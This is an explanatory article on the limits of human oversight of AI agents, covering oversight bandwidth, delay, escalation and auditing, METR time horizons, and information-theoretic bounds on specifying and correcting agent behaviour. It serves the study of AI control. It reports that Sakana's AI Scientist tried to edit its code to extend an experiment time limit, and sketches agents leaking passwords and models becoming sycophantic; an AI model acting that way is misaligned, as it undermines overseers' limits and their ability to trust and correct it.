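# Limits of human oversight of AI agents: bandwidth and delay

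## What a person overseeing an AI agent can see and do

Human oversight of an AI agent means watching what the agent does and approving, correcting or stopping its actions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and reacting to the results. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for a person to respond, an agent can keep working for hours without human input. For example, an agent fixing a bug in a company's billing software opens files, changes them, runs the tests and changes the files again.

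Engineers and psychologists have studied people who supervise automatic machinery for decades, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work to define oversight as a deliberate human activity in which a person monitors a system's operation and output, and intervenes when judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Monitoring requires information to travel from the agent to the person, and intervening requires information to travel back. The rate is limited in both directions, and information from the person also takes time to reach the agent. Both monitoring and intervening become harder when an agent takes thousands of steps in the time a person reads a few.

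### One action, and then the next

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate an agent into a model, a harness and an environment. The model is the language model that proposes each step. The harness is the software around it, which supplies the instructions, offers the tools, keeps the memory and applies the permissions. The environment is whatever the agent's actions change, such as files, websites, a bank account or a laboratory robot. The agent runs in a loop in which the model proposes a step, the harness carries it out with a tool, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. An overseer therefore has to know about the harness and the agent's credentials as well as the model, because they determine whether the agent can, for example, delete the customer database.

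Each pass through the loop can leave a record. The record is tidiest when the agent makes a typed call, which names an operation and its arguments. The service receiving the call checks the caller and the form of the request, logs the request and returns a structured result. An entry for a coding agent might read: 14:02:18, run command, "pytest tests/billing", 3 tests failed, 41 passed. The next two entries might show that the agent opened invoice.py and then replaced line 212.

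Any one of these lines is easy to read. But as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, users often cannot work out from the records why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. The records also get long. In one study the primer cites, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words.

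The log entries form an action sequence, and their order matters. Reading a file of passwords can be routine, and so can uploading a file to an outside server, but doing the first and then the second may be a leak. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. Models have improved a great deal since, but the finding still matters for oversight because a person who checks log entries one at a time is checking the part of the work where agents were already strongest.

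### A worked example and its terms

Suppose a coding agent can choose from 20 kinds of action at each step and takes 200 actions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. A single reviewer who needs 30 seconds to check each action carefully can check 120 an hour without a break. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. They also understate the difficulty of the reviewer's job, because "edit a file" counts as one kind of action whatever the edit contains.

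The *branching factor* is the number of actions the agent can choose from at one step, here 20. Two steps allow 20 × 20 = 400 sequences.

The *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a person or the agent considers when choosing or judging the agent's actions. A reviewer who asks whether a single command is safe uses a horizon of one. Asking where the next ten commands could lead is a much bigger question, with a horizon of ten.

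A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss. A reviewer who presses "approve" or "reject" gives the agent's software at most one bit, and less if approval is nearly certain, because the software could have predicted the answer with near certainty. Picking out one of 20 equally likely actions takes about 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20), so four yes-or-no answers are not enough, since they can distinguish only 16 possibilities.

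*Oversight bandwidth* is the rate at which an overseer can take in information about the agent or send information back to it. The two rates can be very different. The reviewer in the example may read several thousand words of log in an hour but return only 120 yes-or-no answers, which carry at most 120 bits. A typed instruction can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer, but it takes longer to think of and write.

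*Oversight delay* is the time between an agent's action and a correction taking effect. Suppose the agent does not wait for approval, and the reviewer starts checking an action as soon as it appears in the log. The check takes 30 seconds, and by the end the agent has taken its next action and is six seconds from the one after. This is the best case, because it assumes the reviewer was free, looked at the right entry and needed no time to send the correction.

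### Where a person can step in

A person can act before the agent starts, at single actions, while it runs, or after it has finished.

A person can act beforehand by setting rules and permissions. Passi and Singh call this *steering* and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets which folders the agent can open, which outside services it can reach, how much computing time it can use, and which actions need a person's consent. Guidance shapes the work within those limits, for instance by revising the agent's plan with it or breaking a large job into small ones. A rule that the harness enforces applies to every action, however fast the agent works, without a person having to check each one. But somebody has to foresee the problem and put the limit where the agent cannot change it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automated research, the AI Scientist, with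 a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the developers wanted the system to shorten them, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead.

The harness can pause the agent before a single action and send the proposed action to a person for a decision, which is called *escalation*. The person sees the exact command and its arguments before anything happens. The delay doesn't reduce safety, because the agent waits, but it slows the work. If the agent in the example escalated everything, the reviewer would need 100 minutes to review an hour's worth of actions. Approval may also become a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve an already computed decision gives only "a veneer of human oversight" to what remains an automated process. They accept that a human in the loop, the usual name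 for this arrangement, can control a system effectively, but they ask for an argument that the particular arrangement does so, since a person's presence alone doesn't prove it.

An overseer can watch an agent live without pausing it, reading the log as it grows and interrupting when something looks wrong. Passi and Singh's term *real-time monitoring* covers both this and the approval of actions mid-run. They argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Manheim and Homewood add that the person must be able to step in before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection, for example, is too fast for anyone to supervise pulse by pulse, so engineers build the limits into the system instead.

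Manheim and Homewood think speed is only part of the problem with overseeing software changes. Developers of complex systems very often do not understand what a code change will do, so in their view watching a language model make such changes in real time is not meaningful oversight. This is hard to dispute for a change that touches a dozen old modules, and a slower agent would not help much there, but it seems too strong for a small edit in a well-understood program.

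*Post-hoc auditing*, the review of outputs and records after the run, removes the time pressure. The auditor can read the whole sequence and ask how the agent got its result. Scientists in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed did this and found that an agent's correct-looking average was based on a single fly. But an auditor can undo only reversible actions. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it finds it in time, but a company whose agent has emailed its customer list to a stranger can do little more than learn from the event and change the permissions.

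### Oversight and control

People ordinarily call all of this oversight. Manheim and Homewood use the word more narrowly, and their distinction is useful when someone claims that an agent is "under human oversight". By *control* they mean operational measures, before or during a system's use, that aim to prevent failures. By *oversight* they mean review after the event, or management and policy work, that detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them in future. They call the two together *supervision*. Oversight therefore prevents a failure only when combined with some form of control, which a reviewer lacks if they can read everything but cannot stop anything.

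| Point of intervention | Passi and Singh's practice | Manheim and Homewood's category | Can the person prevent the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and permissions set beforehand | Steering | Control | Yes, if a rule covers it |
| Approval of single actions | Real-time monitoring | Control, with a human in the loop | Yes |
| Watching live | Real-time monitoring | Active oversight, which can trigger control | Only actions still to come |
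| Audit after the run | Post-hoc auditing | Oversight | No |

The boundary between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood classify live watching as "active oversight", although it happens in real time, and they also count pre-release attack testing as oversight. In one of their examples, a factory line has a quality inspector at the end. A manager can describe the line as an automated machine with separate oversight, or as one larger system that contains its own control. They accept either description as long as management documents how the supervision works. For an agent, it is worth documenting which failures the arrangement can stop and how quickly.

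Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses the broad sense of oversight. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance on it, overriding its output and stopping it. This is meant to reduce the risks that, according to Gaube and colleagues, technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Under the changes reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products.

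### How long agents work alone

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given reliability. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability. This was the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* relays METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

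METR has since extended the test. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A higher estimate, 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, comes from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index, not from measurements on tasks of that length.

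*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Figures from daily work are lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses an 80% success threshold and estimates that agents meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. His OpenAI figure includes his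 own upward adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to expect the benchmark's 16-hour figure to hold in daily work.

Zhu and Cai point out that the horizon uses human completion time to represent a task's difficulty, not how long an overseer can safely leave an agent unattended, and that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half needed at least one human intervention. The people who might intervene are also dividing their attention among agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were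 running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

METR's time horizon, which counts hours of human work, is also easy to confuse with the planning horizon, which counts the agent's own steps. Suppose the agent in the example takes two hours to finish a job that would take an expert 16. At 200 actions an hour, it takes 400 actions. A reviewer who approves them one by one still has a planning horizon of one. To judge the whole job in advance, the reviewer would need a horizon of 400, with 20 kinds of action available at every step.

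## How many action sequences there are, and what it takes to say which are allowed

An overseer who wants to decide beforehand what an agent may do over many steps has to consider sequences of actions. Each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by the branching factor b, so a planning horizon of T steps has b^T possible sequences. The coding agent in the example has 20 kinds of action and takes ten steps in three minutes, so three minutes of work has 20^10, or about 10^13, possible sequences. An hour of work has about 10^260.

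How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to tell the machine. Picking out a single sequence takes only log2(b^T) = T × log2 b bits, or about 43 bits for the ten steps. The number of bits grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the full hour of 200 actions takes about 860 bits. Dictating an hour of work is still impractical, because the overseer would have to know all 200 steps in advance, and someone who knew them would have little need for an agent.

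Usually, though, the overseer wants to specify a set of allowed sequences and let the agent choose among them. If any set is possible, the overseer has to give a yes or no for every sequence, which takes b^T bits, here about 10^13. A code that shortens the description of some sets must lengthen others, because a message of k bits can distinguish at most 2^k sets and there are 2^(b^T) sets. Fewer than one set in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, an overseer would need about 32,000 years to specify one arbitrary set of ten-step sequences, each covering three minutes of the agent's work.

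In practice, people write permissions as rules, and a short rule can cover an enormous set of sequences. Banning one of the 20 kinds of action takes 4.3 bits, enough to identify the action, and removes about 40% of the ten-step sequences, or four trillion of them. Over 200 steps, the same ban removes more than 99.99%. A ban on a harmless action removes just as many, so these figures don't measure how useful a ban is. Short rules also can't specify most sets, because almost no sets have a short description. But the sets people care about aren't picked at random, and many of them do have short descriptions.

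### What makes the problem smaller

Many action sequences end in the same result. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) uses a four-by-four grid in which a robot can move up, right, down or left. Ten moves give more than a million sequences, but every sequence ends on one of 16 squares. If only the robot's position matters, an overseer can say which of the four actions are allowed on each square in 64 bits, however long the robot runs. Much of a coding agent's work is similar. The agent can edit five files in 120 different orders and produce the same program, so a reviewer can read the program and ignore the order.

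Agents are also fairly predictable. After a failed test, a coding agent will probably open the file that failed. If each action carries one bit of surprise on average, instead of the 4.3 bits it would carry if 20 actions were equally likely, there are about a thousand typical ten-step sequences. A reviewer could learn the common patterns among them. This would help the reviewer catch routine errors, but it would help much less with rare and damaging actions, which are likely to occur in sequences outside that thousand.

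The overseer can save more bits by specifying a group of acceptable sequences instead of a single one. If any one of a million sequences would do the job equally well, pointing the agent to that group takes about 23 bits, compared with 43 for one exact sequence. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes in general how the number of bits a message needs falls as its receiver tolerates more error. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys its use for learners that aim for a good-enough plan because finding the best one would take too much information. In the bound the paper reports, the reward that such a learner may lose grows with the error it tolerates and with the number of steps in the task.

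Some rules depend only on the current step, so the harness can check each action without knowing what came before. A list that marks each of the 20 kinds of action as permitted or forbidden takes 20 bits, whatever the length of the run. Tool permissions mostly work like this.

### When each step is acceptable and the sequence is not

A step-by-step list of allowed actions cannot stop the password leak described earlier, because reading the file and uploading to an outside server are each acceptable, and the harm comes from doing one after the other. The overseer could ban either action, but then the agent could not do jobs that need it. Checking the company's files afterward doesn't help either, because the leak leaves them unchanged.

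A rule that lets an agent transfer up to $1,000 at a time without approval also allows 50 transfers of $900 each, or $45,000 in total. Chen gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that tends to break down when it turns right twice in a row, though either turn is fine by itself.

Supervisory control theory is a formal tool engineers use for rules of this kind. It deals with systems that move through discrete events, and it adds a supervisor that disables some of the events that could come next. Chen adapts the theory to agents that learn by trial and error. After each action, the supervisor takes the whole sequence so far and returns the set of actions the agent may take next, and the agent chooses freely from that set. Formally, if L is the set of allowed sequences and s is the sequence so far, the supervisor allows action a exactly when s followed by a is in L.

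To prevent the password leak, the supervisor only has to remember whether the agent has read the password file. It allows all 20 kinds of action until the agent reads the file, then blocks only uploads. This rules out about 9% of the ten-step sequences, nearly 900 billion, and the agent can still upload files in any run where it hasn't read the passwords. A programmer could write the supervisor as an *automaton*, a table with one row for each situation it has to distinguish and one column for each action. Each entry either blocks the action or gives the row to use next. With two rows (file unread and file read) and 20 columns, the table takes at most 63 bits.

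| What the overseer states | Bits | Time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on one kind of action | 4.3 | Under half a second |
| A list of permitted kinds of action | 20 | 2 seconds |
| One exact ten-step sequence | 43 | 4 seconds |
| A history-based rule with two rows | 63 | 6 seconds |
| A history-based rule with 100 rows | About 13,300 | 22 minutes |
| An arbitrary set of ten-step sequences | About 10^13 | About 32,000 years |

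Chen proves that a supervisor exists for any set of allowed sequences that is *prefix-closed*, meaning that if a sequence is allowed, so is every shorter sequence it begins with. An automaton that recognises the set can serve as the supervisor, and the designer does not need a model of the agent's surroundings. This is an advantage when supervising an agent on the open internet, which nobody can model in full.

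The supervisor in the theorem can only switch actions off. It can keep the agent from reporting a job as finished until the agent has restored the backup, but it cannot make the agent restore the backup. If the rules switch off every action before the agent reaches its goal, the agent gets stuck, and Chen notes that its behaviour still meets the specification. Getting stuck is harmless for a robot on a grid, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage than the step that the rules blocked.

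Rules about an agent's past actions can be less restrictive than rules about its location. On Chen's grid, the ban on two right turns in a row still lets the robot turn right on any square if it arrives by a suitable route. If the robot may go right only after two moves up, however, it can never go right from the lower two rows, and it may miss the best route. Designers can use Chen's test to check in advance whether a rule has this effect, but only if the surroundings are fully known and free of chance.

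A supervisor can be proven to exist and still be very large. Every set of ten-step sequences, along with their beginnings, satisfies the theorem, but the table for an arbitrary set would need hundreds of billions of entries. The supervisor also has to recognise the actions it is meant to block. Suppose the agent copies a password into notes.txt and uploads that file. To catch this, the supervisor has to track which files contain secrets, and with 30 files there are over a billion combinations of clean and tainted. A table of that size is impractical, but the rule fits in one sentence: mark any file that receives secret data, and block uploads of marked files. A program can keep track of the marks. But if the agent describes the password in its own words in a message to a colleague, it is no longer clear what to mark.

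This difficulty depends more on the distinctions the overseer can draw than on the number of sequences. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) studies what happens when two parties with different amounts of memory follow the same events. Each party groups together histories it cannot tell apart. In one small simulated world, a party with 16 units of memory separates 781 groups and a party with one unit separates 289. If the first sends the second too little information to split the merged groups, some of what it intends is lost whatever code they agree on. When all groups are equally likely, the threshold is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the two counts, here about 1.4 bits a step. Nixon lists an AI model reporting to a human overseer as one application, with the person as the party with less memory. The theorems concern small, fully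 specified worlds and assume that both parties observe the same history, so they apply to real overseers at most by analogy, though the analogy seems sound. A reviewer who sees "edited config.yaml" for two edits, one harmless and one that opens a network port, cannot write a rule that allows one and bans the other.

### How fast people can pass information on

Zheng and Meister of the California Institute of Technology arrive at 10 bits a second by counting the different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, and converting the count to bits. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the typist works at 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random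 letters, which nobody can guess.

Finger speed might be the limit in that case, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate perception from action. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube's arrangement holds about 65 bits, which gives 12 bits a second for perception alone. The holder of a record for memorising binary digits took in about five bits a second over five minutes, and a champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits a second.

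The figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a fairly wide range. The same survey lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, speech at 39, and object recognition at 30 to 50. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle concludes from the evidence that the rate is tens of bits a second, with a ceiling under 50. He was writing for Paradromics, which makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in the higher number, but the survey's own table supports him. The disagreement changes little for oversight, because stating the arbitrary set would still take about 6,500 years at 50 bits a second.

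A more basic objection is that people take in more than this, since even a glance at a room seems full of detail. Zheng and Meister reply that the detail is largely an illusion, because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze and people fill in the rest by looking around. They also doubt that photographic memory exists, because anyone who had it would win memory contests. Their measure leaves out activities with no right answer, such as dancing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the rate covers only differences that change the result, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. That is the right measure for an overseer, whose message matters only if it changes what the agent does.

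Ten bits a second is a generous estimate of how fast an overseer can send information. It comes from skilled people doing practised tasks, who already know what they want to type or say. The reviewer in the example studies an action for 30 seconds before pressing a button, and spends nearly all of that time deciding, which a faster link would not speed up. Zheng and Meister predict that even someone with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well.

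The reviewer's 120 approval decisions an hour carry at most 120 bits, while a person working at 10 bits a second could send 36,000. The total is lower when the answers are predictable. If the reviewer approves 95 actions in 100, each answer carries about 0.29 bits on average, or about 34 bits an hour. At 99 in 100, the total is about ten bits an hour. The instruction "Don't touch the invoices table" takes a few seconds to type and carries around 30 bits, roughly as much as an hour of decisions at the 95% approval rate.

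Comparisons provide little more information. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, which also gives at most one bit. Ranking four answers gives up to 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders, but the person has to read all four.

Yes-or-no answers convey the most information when each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Twenty such answers, as in the game of Twenty Questions, can single out one item in a million, and 44 can single out one of the 10^13 action sequences. Requests for approval come up in whatever order the agent works, and the answer is nearly always yes, so an approval carries little information. A refusal is rarer and so carries more, but it does not tell the agent what to do instead. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it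 must counter, and a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has just two.

### A limit on learning from feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, asks how well a machine can do what people want when it learns this only from their feedback. He models the person as a communication link with two stages. The person first turns what they truly want into a judgement about the case at hand, then turns that judgement into feedback the machine can observe, such as a rating. Each stage has a *channel capacity*, the most information it can reliably carry per piece of feedback, and the two stages together can carry no more than the smaller capacity. A better feedback form therefore won't help a reviewer who cannot work out what the agent has done, and understanding more helps little if the reviewer has only an "approve" button.

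The model yields a lower limit on the machine's errors. Suppose there are M possible goals, all equally likely, and each has its own right action. Taking the right action costs at most ε, and taking one meant for another goal costs at least ε + Δ. If the feedback carries C bits, then

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log2 M),

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. With 1,024 possible goals, log2 M is 10. Let a right action cost nothing and a wrong one cost 1. If the machine gets one bit of feedback, it must fail at least 80% of the time. With five bits the limit falls to 40%, and with nine it disappears. If exactly one of the 10^13 ten-step sequences is right and the overseer's feedback is a single approval, the machine fails at least 95% of the time. Turned round, the formula gives the capacity needed for a chosen error rate, and this grows in proportion to log2 M. An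 overseer with more complicated wishes has to send more bits.

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot push errors below the limit. This holds within the model because the model draws a new goal for each example and lets the machine act only on the feedback and context for the current case. If the overseer's goal stays the same for a month, the machine can combine the month's answers, and ten well-chosen answers may identify a goal that one answer could not. So the limit applies most strongly to an agent whose jobs differ in ways that earlier feedback did not cover.

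Cao pairs this with an upper limit on errors, taken from a branch of learning theory known as PAC-Bayes. With high probability, the expected loss is no more than

training loss + √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of examples, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and KL measures how far the data have moved the machine from its starting assumptions. Cao shows that average KL has a ceiling that rises with m times the capacity. Linking the two limits this way gives only a weak guarantee. If KL reaches its ceiling, m cancels out. At one bit per example, the square-root term then adds at least 0.59 to the bound on a loss that can never exceed 1. At three bits it adds more than 1, so the guarantee is empty.

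The upper and lower limits also refer to the same kind of error only under matching conditions, including training data drawn from the artificial mixture of goals that Cao uses for the lower limit. He acknowledges that users must check for each task that a wrong action does as much harm as he assumes in the model, and he leaves measuring real people's capacities to future work. He also suggests that once a machine has extracted all the useful information from the feedback, further training fits the quirks of the people who gave it. This would help explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems don't test it.

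### Agreement over many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, lets information travel both ways. His model has N parties, people and AI systems together, and M objectives, such as being helpful or protecting privacy. The parties exchange messages and revise their beliefs until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective agree to within a margin ε. He assumes ideal conditions, in which everyone reasons perfectly, cooperates and has unlimited computing power. In the worst case they still have to exchange a number of bits on the order of

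M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication needed for agreement, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. Halving the margin of error adds little by comparison, so precise agreement on a few matters takes much less communication than agreement on many. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's own summary, treats the number of objectives as a more serious obstacle in practice than the number of parties, because AI systems often need to agree only with people and not with one another.

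Nayebi also shows that, under what he regards as natural assumptions about how the parties communicate, the work needed to reach agreement grows in proportion to D, the number of situations that an objective may need to distinguish. If every ten-step sequence counts as a separate situation, D is about 10^13, the same as the number of bits in a complete list of allowed sequences. For parties that have limited computing power and learn by sampling cases, the work can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. In one of his examples, the figure exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also proves an upper bound reasonably close to the lower one, so the ideal parties do eventually reach agreement.

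The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, presents these bounds as limits on alignment itself, whatever the method. That is fair for guarantees that must hold in every case. Nayebi reasons that if ideal parties need a lot of communication to agree, real ones can only find it harder. But a worst-case bound concerns the hardest possible set of objectives, and people's actual objectives overlap a great deal. An agent that has learned not to delete a customer's records needs little more instruction to avoid corrupting them. The bounds show that no method can guarantee alignment with little communication for every possible set of objectives, but they don't determine how much communication a particular set requires.

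Nayebi draws fairly hopeful conclusions. A coding agent has to write working, documented code, not settle moral philosophy, so its list of objectives can be short. Testers can concentrate on the situations where failure would be most serious instead of trying to cover them all. As a target that suits many uses, he proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and does not resist being switched off. His version has five objectives in strict order: wait for human approval, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, keep side effects small, and only then do the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on an objective above it.

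A reader of the summary objected that strict ordering may not work as intended, because an agent will keep working on its first objective unless it is certain that it can do nothing more for it, and so may never get to the rest. Nayebi answered that the objectives above the task are tests of a single step. For example, waiting for approval satisfies the first objective at once, so the agent doesn't need to forecast anything. The reader accepted this for the mathematics but thought it would be hard to get a real AI system to judge its steps so short-sightedly.

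He also shows that no method can verify, for every possible program, that it will stay safe indefinitely, but that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. He recommends checking short stretches repeatedly. This suits an overseer with little bandwidth, but each check needs information from the earlier ones. If each check covers ten steps and starts from scratch, an agent that reads the password file at step nine and uploads data at step eleven will pass both checks.

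### Short instructions and shared background

These calculations seem to overlook how people give instructions. A manager can tell an experienced bookkeeper to "close the books for March" and get days of correct work from those five words. The instruction only has to identify a job the bookkeeper already knows, because training and habit supply the detail. Instructions to language models can be just as short, because the models are trained on a vast amount of human writing. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about a paralysed person directing a robotic exoskeleton, who needs only a few words if the robot can predict what they are likely to want.

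The theoretical results are consistent with this. Agreement is hard to reach in Nayebi's general case partly because the parties may start from different beliefs, and it is much easier when they share a common starting point. In Cao's formula, M is the number of goals that remain open once the machine knows the context, so if background knowledge cuts 1,024 possible goals to four, log2 M falls from ten to two, and a single bit of feedback removes the lower limit. The bits of background knowledge still had to reach the machine, but most of them arrived during training, and nobody has to send them again with each instruction.

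So the objection holds when the machine already assigns a high probability to what the overseer means. If that probability is one half, one bit is enough to specify the intended reading. If it is one in a thousand, the overseer needs about ten bits, and first has to notice the misunderstanding. Background knowledge is most reliable for common jobs with settled conventions, such as formatting a date or issuing a standard refund. It is less reliable when the company has unusual rules, when the request has no precedent, or when training has rewarded the machine for something slightly different from what its users want. The AI Scientist's developers knew what the time limit was for, but the system still tried to extend it.

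When an instruction is short, the model's interpretation determines which of the 10^13 sequences count as allowed. "Don't share confidential data" has a definite effect on an agent's behaviour only because the model has a working notion of what counts as confidential and what counts as sharing. The overseer did not supply that notion and cannot infer it from the instruction. They can test it on cases, but the same shortage of bits limits testing. Suppose the model's notion differs from the overseer's in one case out of 10,000. A reviewer who checks 120 random cases in an hour has about a 1% chance of finding the difference, and would need more than 80 hours, on average, to find it once.

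## How much information it takes to correct an agent while it runs

An overseer who corrects an agent as it works needs to send less information than one who specifies the allowed sequences of steps beforehand, because the agent picks its own steps and the overseer responds only when something goes wrong. How much information the overseer must send depends on how many different responses the errors require and how fast an error grows before a response arrives.

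### Ashby's regulation game

W. Ross Ashby helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby, in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, treats regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, which is a row in a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. Here is a small version with four disturbances and two responses:

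| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fault x |
| 2 | Fault x | Fixed |
| 3 | Fault y | Fault z |
| 4 | Fault z | Fault y |

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so each disturbance needs a different response to reach a given outcome. The regulator can answer disturbance 1 with A and disturbance 2 with B, and both end in "Fixed". Answering 3 with A and 4 with B makes both end in fault y. Two outcomes remain, and no other choice leaves fewer, because with two responses, at most two disturbances can reach the same outcome. In general, with D disturbances and R responses, at least D/R outcomes remain. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities *variety*, and his law of requisite variety is named for the variety a regulator needs.

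Suppose the coding agent can make 20 kinds of error, each needing a different remedy, and the reviewer has two responses. At least ten outcomes are still possible, and the reviewer wants only one of them. Each response remedies at most one kind of error, so at least 18 kinds have no remedy.

The law also has a form for errors that differ in how often they occur. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity, written H, is the average number of bits it takes to identify its value. For N equally likely values it is log2 N, and it is lower when some values are likelier than others. If D, R and O now stand for the disturbance, the response and the outcome, then

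H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If an agent can make 20 equally likely errors, the entropy of the error, H(D), is 4.3 bits. A choice between two responses has an entropy of at most one bit, so at least 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain, the same as with ten equally likely outcomes.

If one kind of error makes up 90% of the total and the other 19 kinds share the rest equally, H(D) falls to about 0.9 bits. This is less than the one bit that two responses can supply, so the entropy form no longer sets a limit. The reviewer can use one response for the common error and the other for one of the rare kinds, which remedies 90.5% of errors but leaves 18 kinds with no remedy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the rare errors do, which entropy does not measure.

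A reviewer can also combine responses over time. Five presses of two buttons make 32 patterns, enough to specify any of the 20 remedies if the agent's software is programmed to decode them. At 120 presses an hour, this takes two and a half minutes, during which the agent takes eight more steps. The reviewer's ability to correct the agent therefore depends on how many different responses the reviewer can give before it is too late.

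In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) include time in their version of the law of requisite variety. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone who can set and change the goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety; and enough agreement between the goals of the system's parts. They count how often someone can intervene as part of variety, and treat slow reactions as one way to have too little. A reviewer who can press the same buttons ten times as often as another therefore has more variety.

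### When a stop command is enough

Ashby's limit depends on the assumption that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. A stop command breaks that assumption, because it leaves a halted task whether the agent has edited the wrong file or is about to email a customer list. If the reviewer accepts a halted task as the outcome of every error, two responses (continue and stop) are enough, however many kinds of error there are.

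Stopping an agent when it makes an error leaves its task unfinished. If the agent makes an error at one step in 200 on average, and the reviewer ends the run each time, the agent finishes only about 13% of jobs that take 400 steps. Stopping it can still be worthwhile. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A company that stops its agent no longer decides whether the billing software gets fixed today, but it still decides whether customers receive wrong bills.

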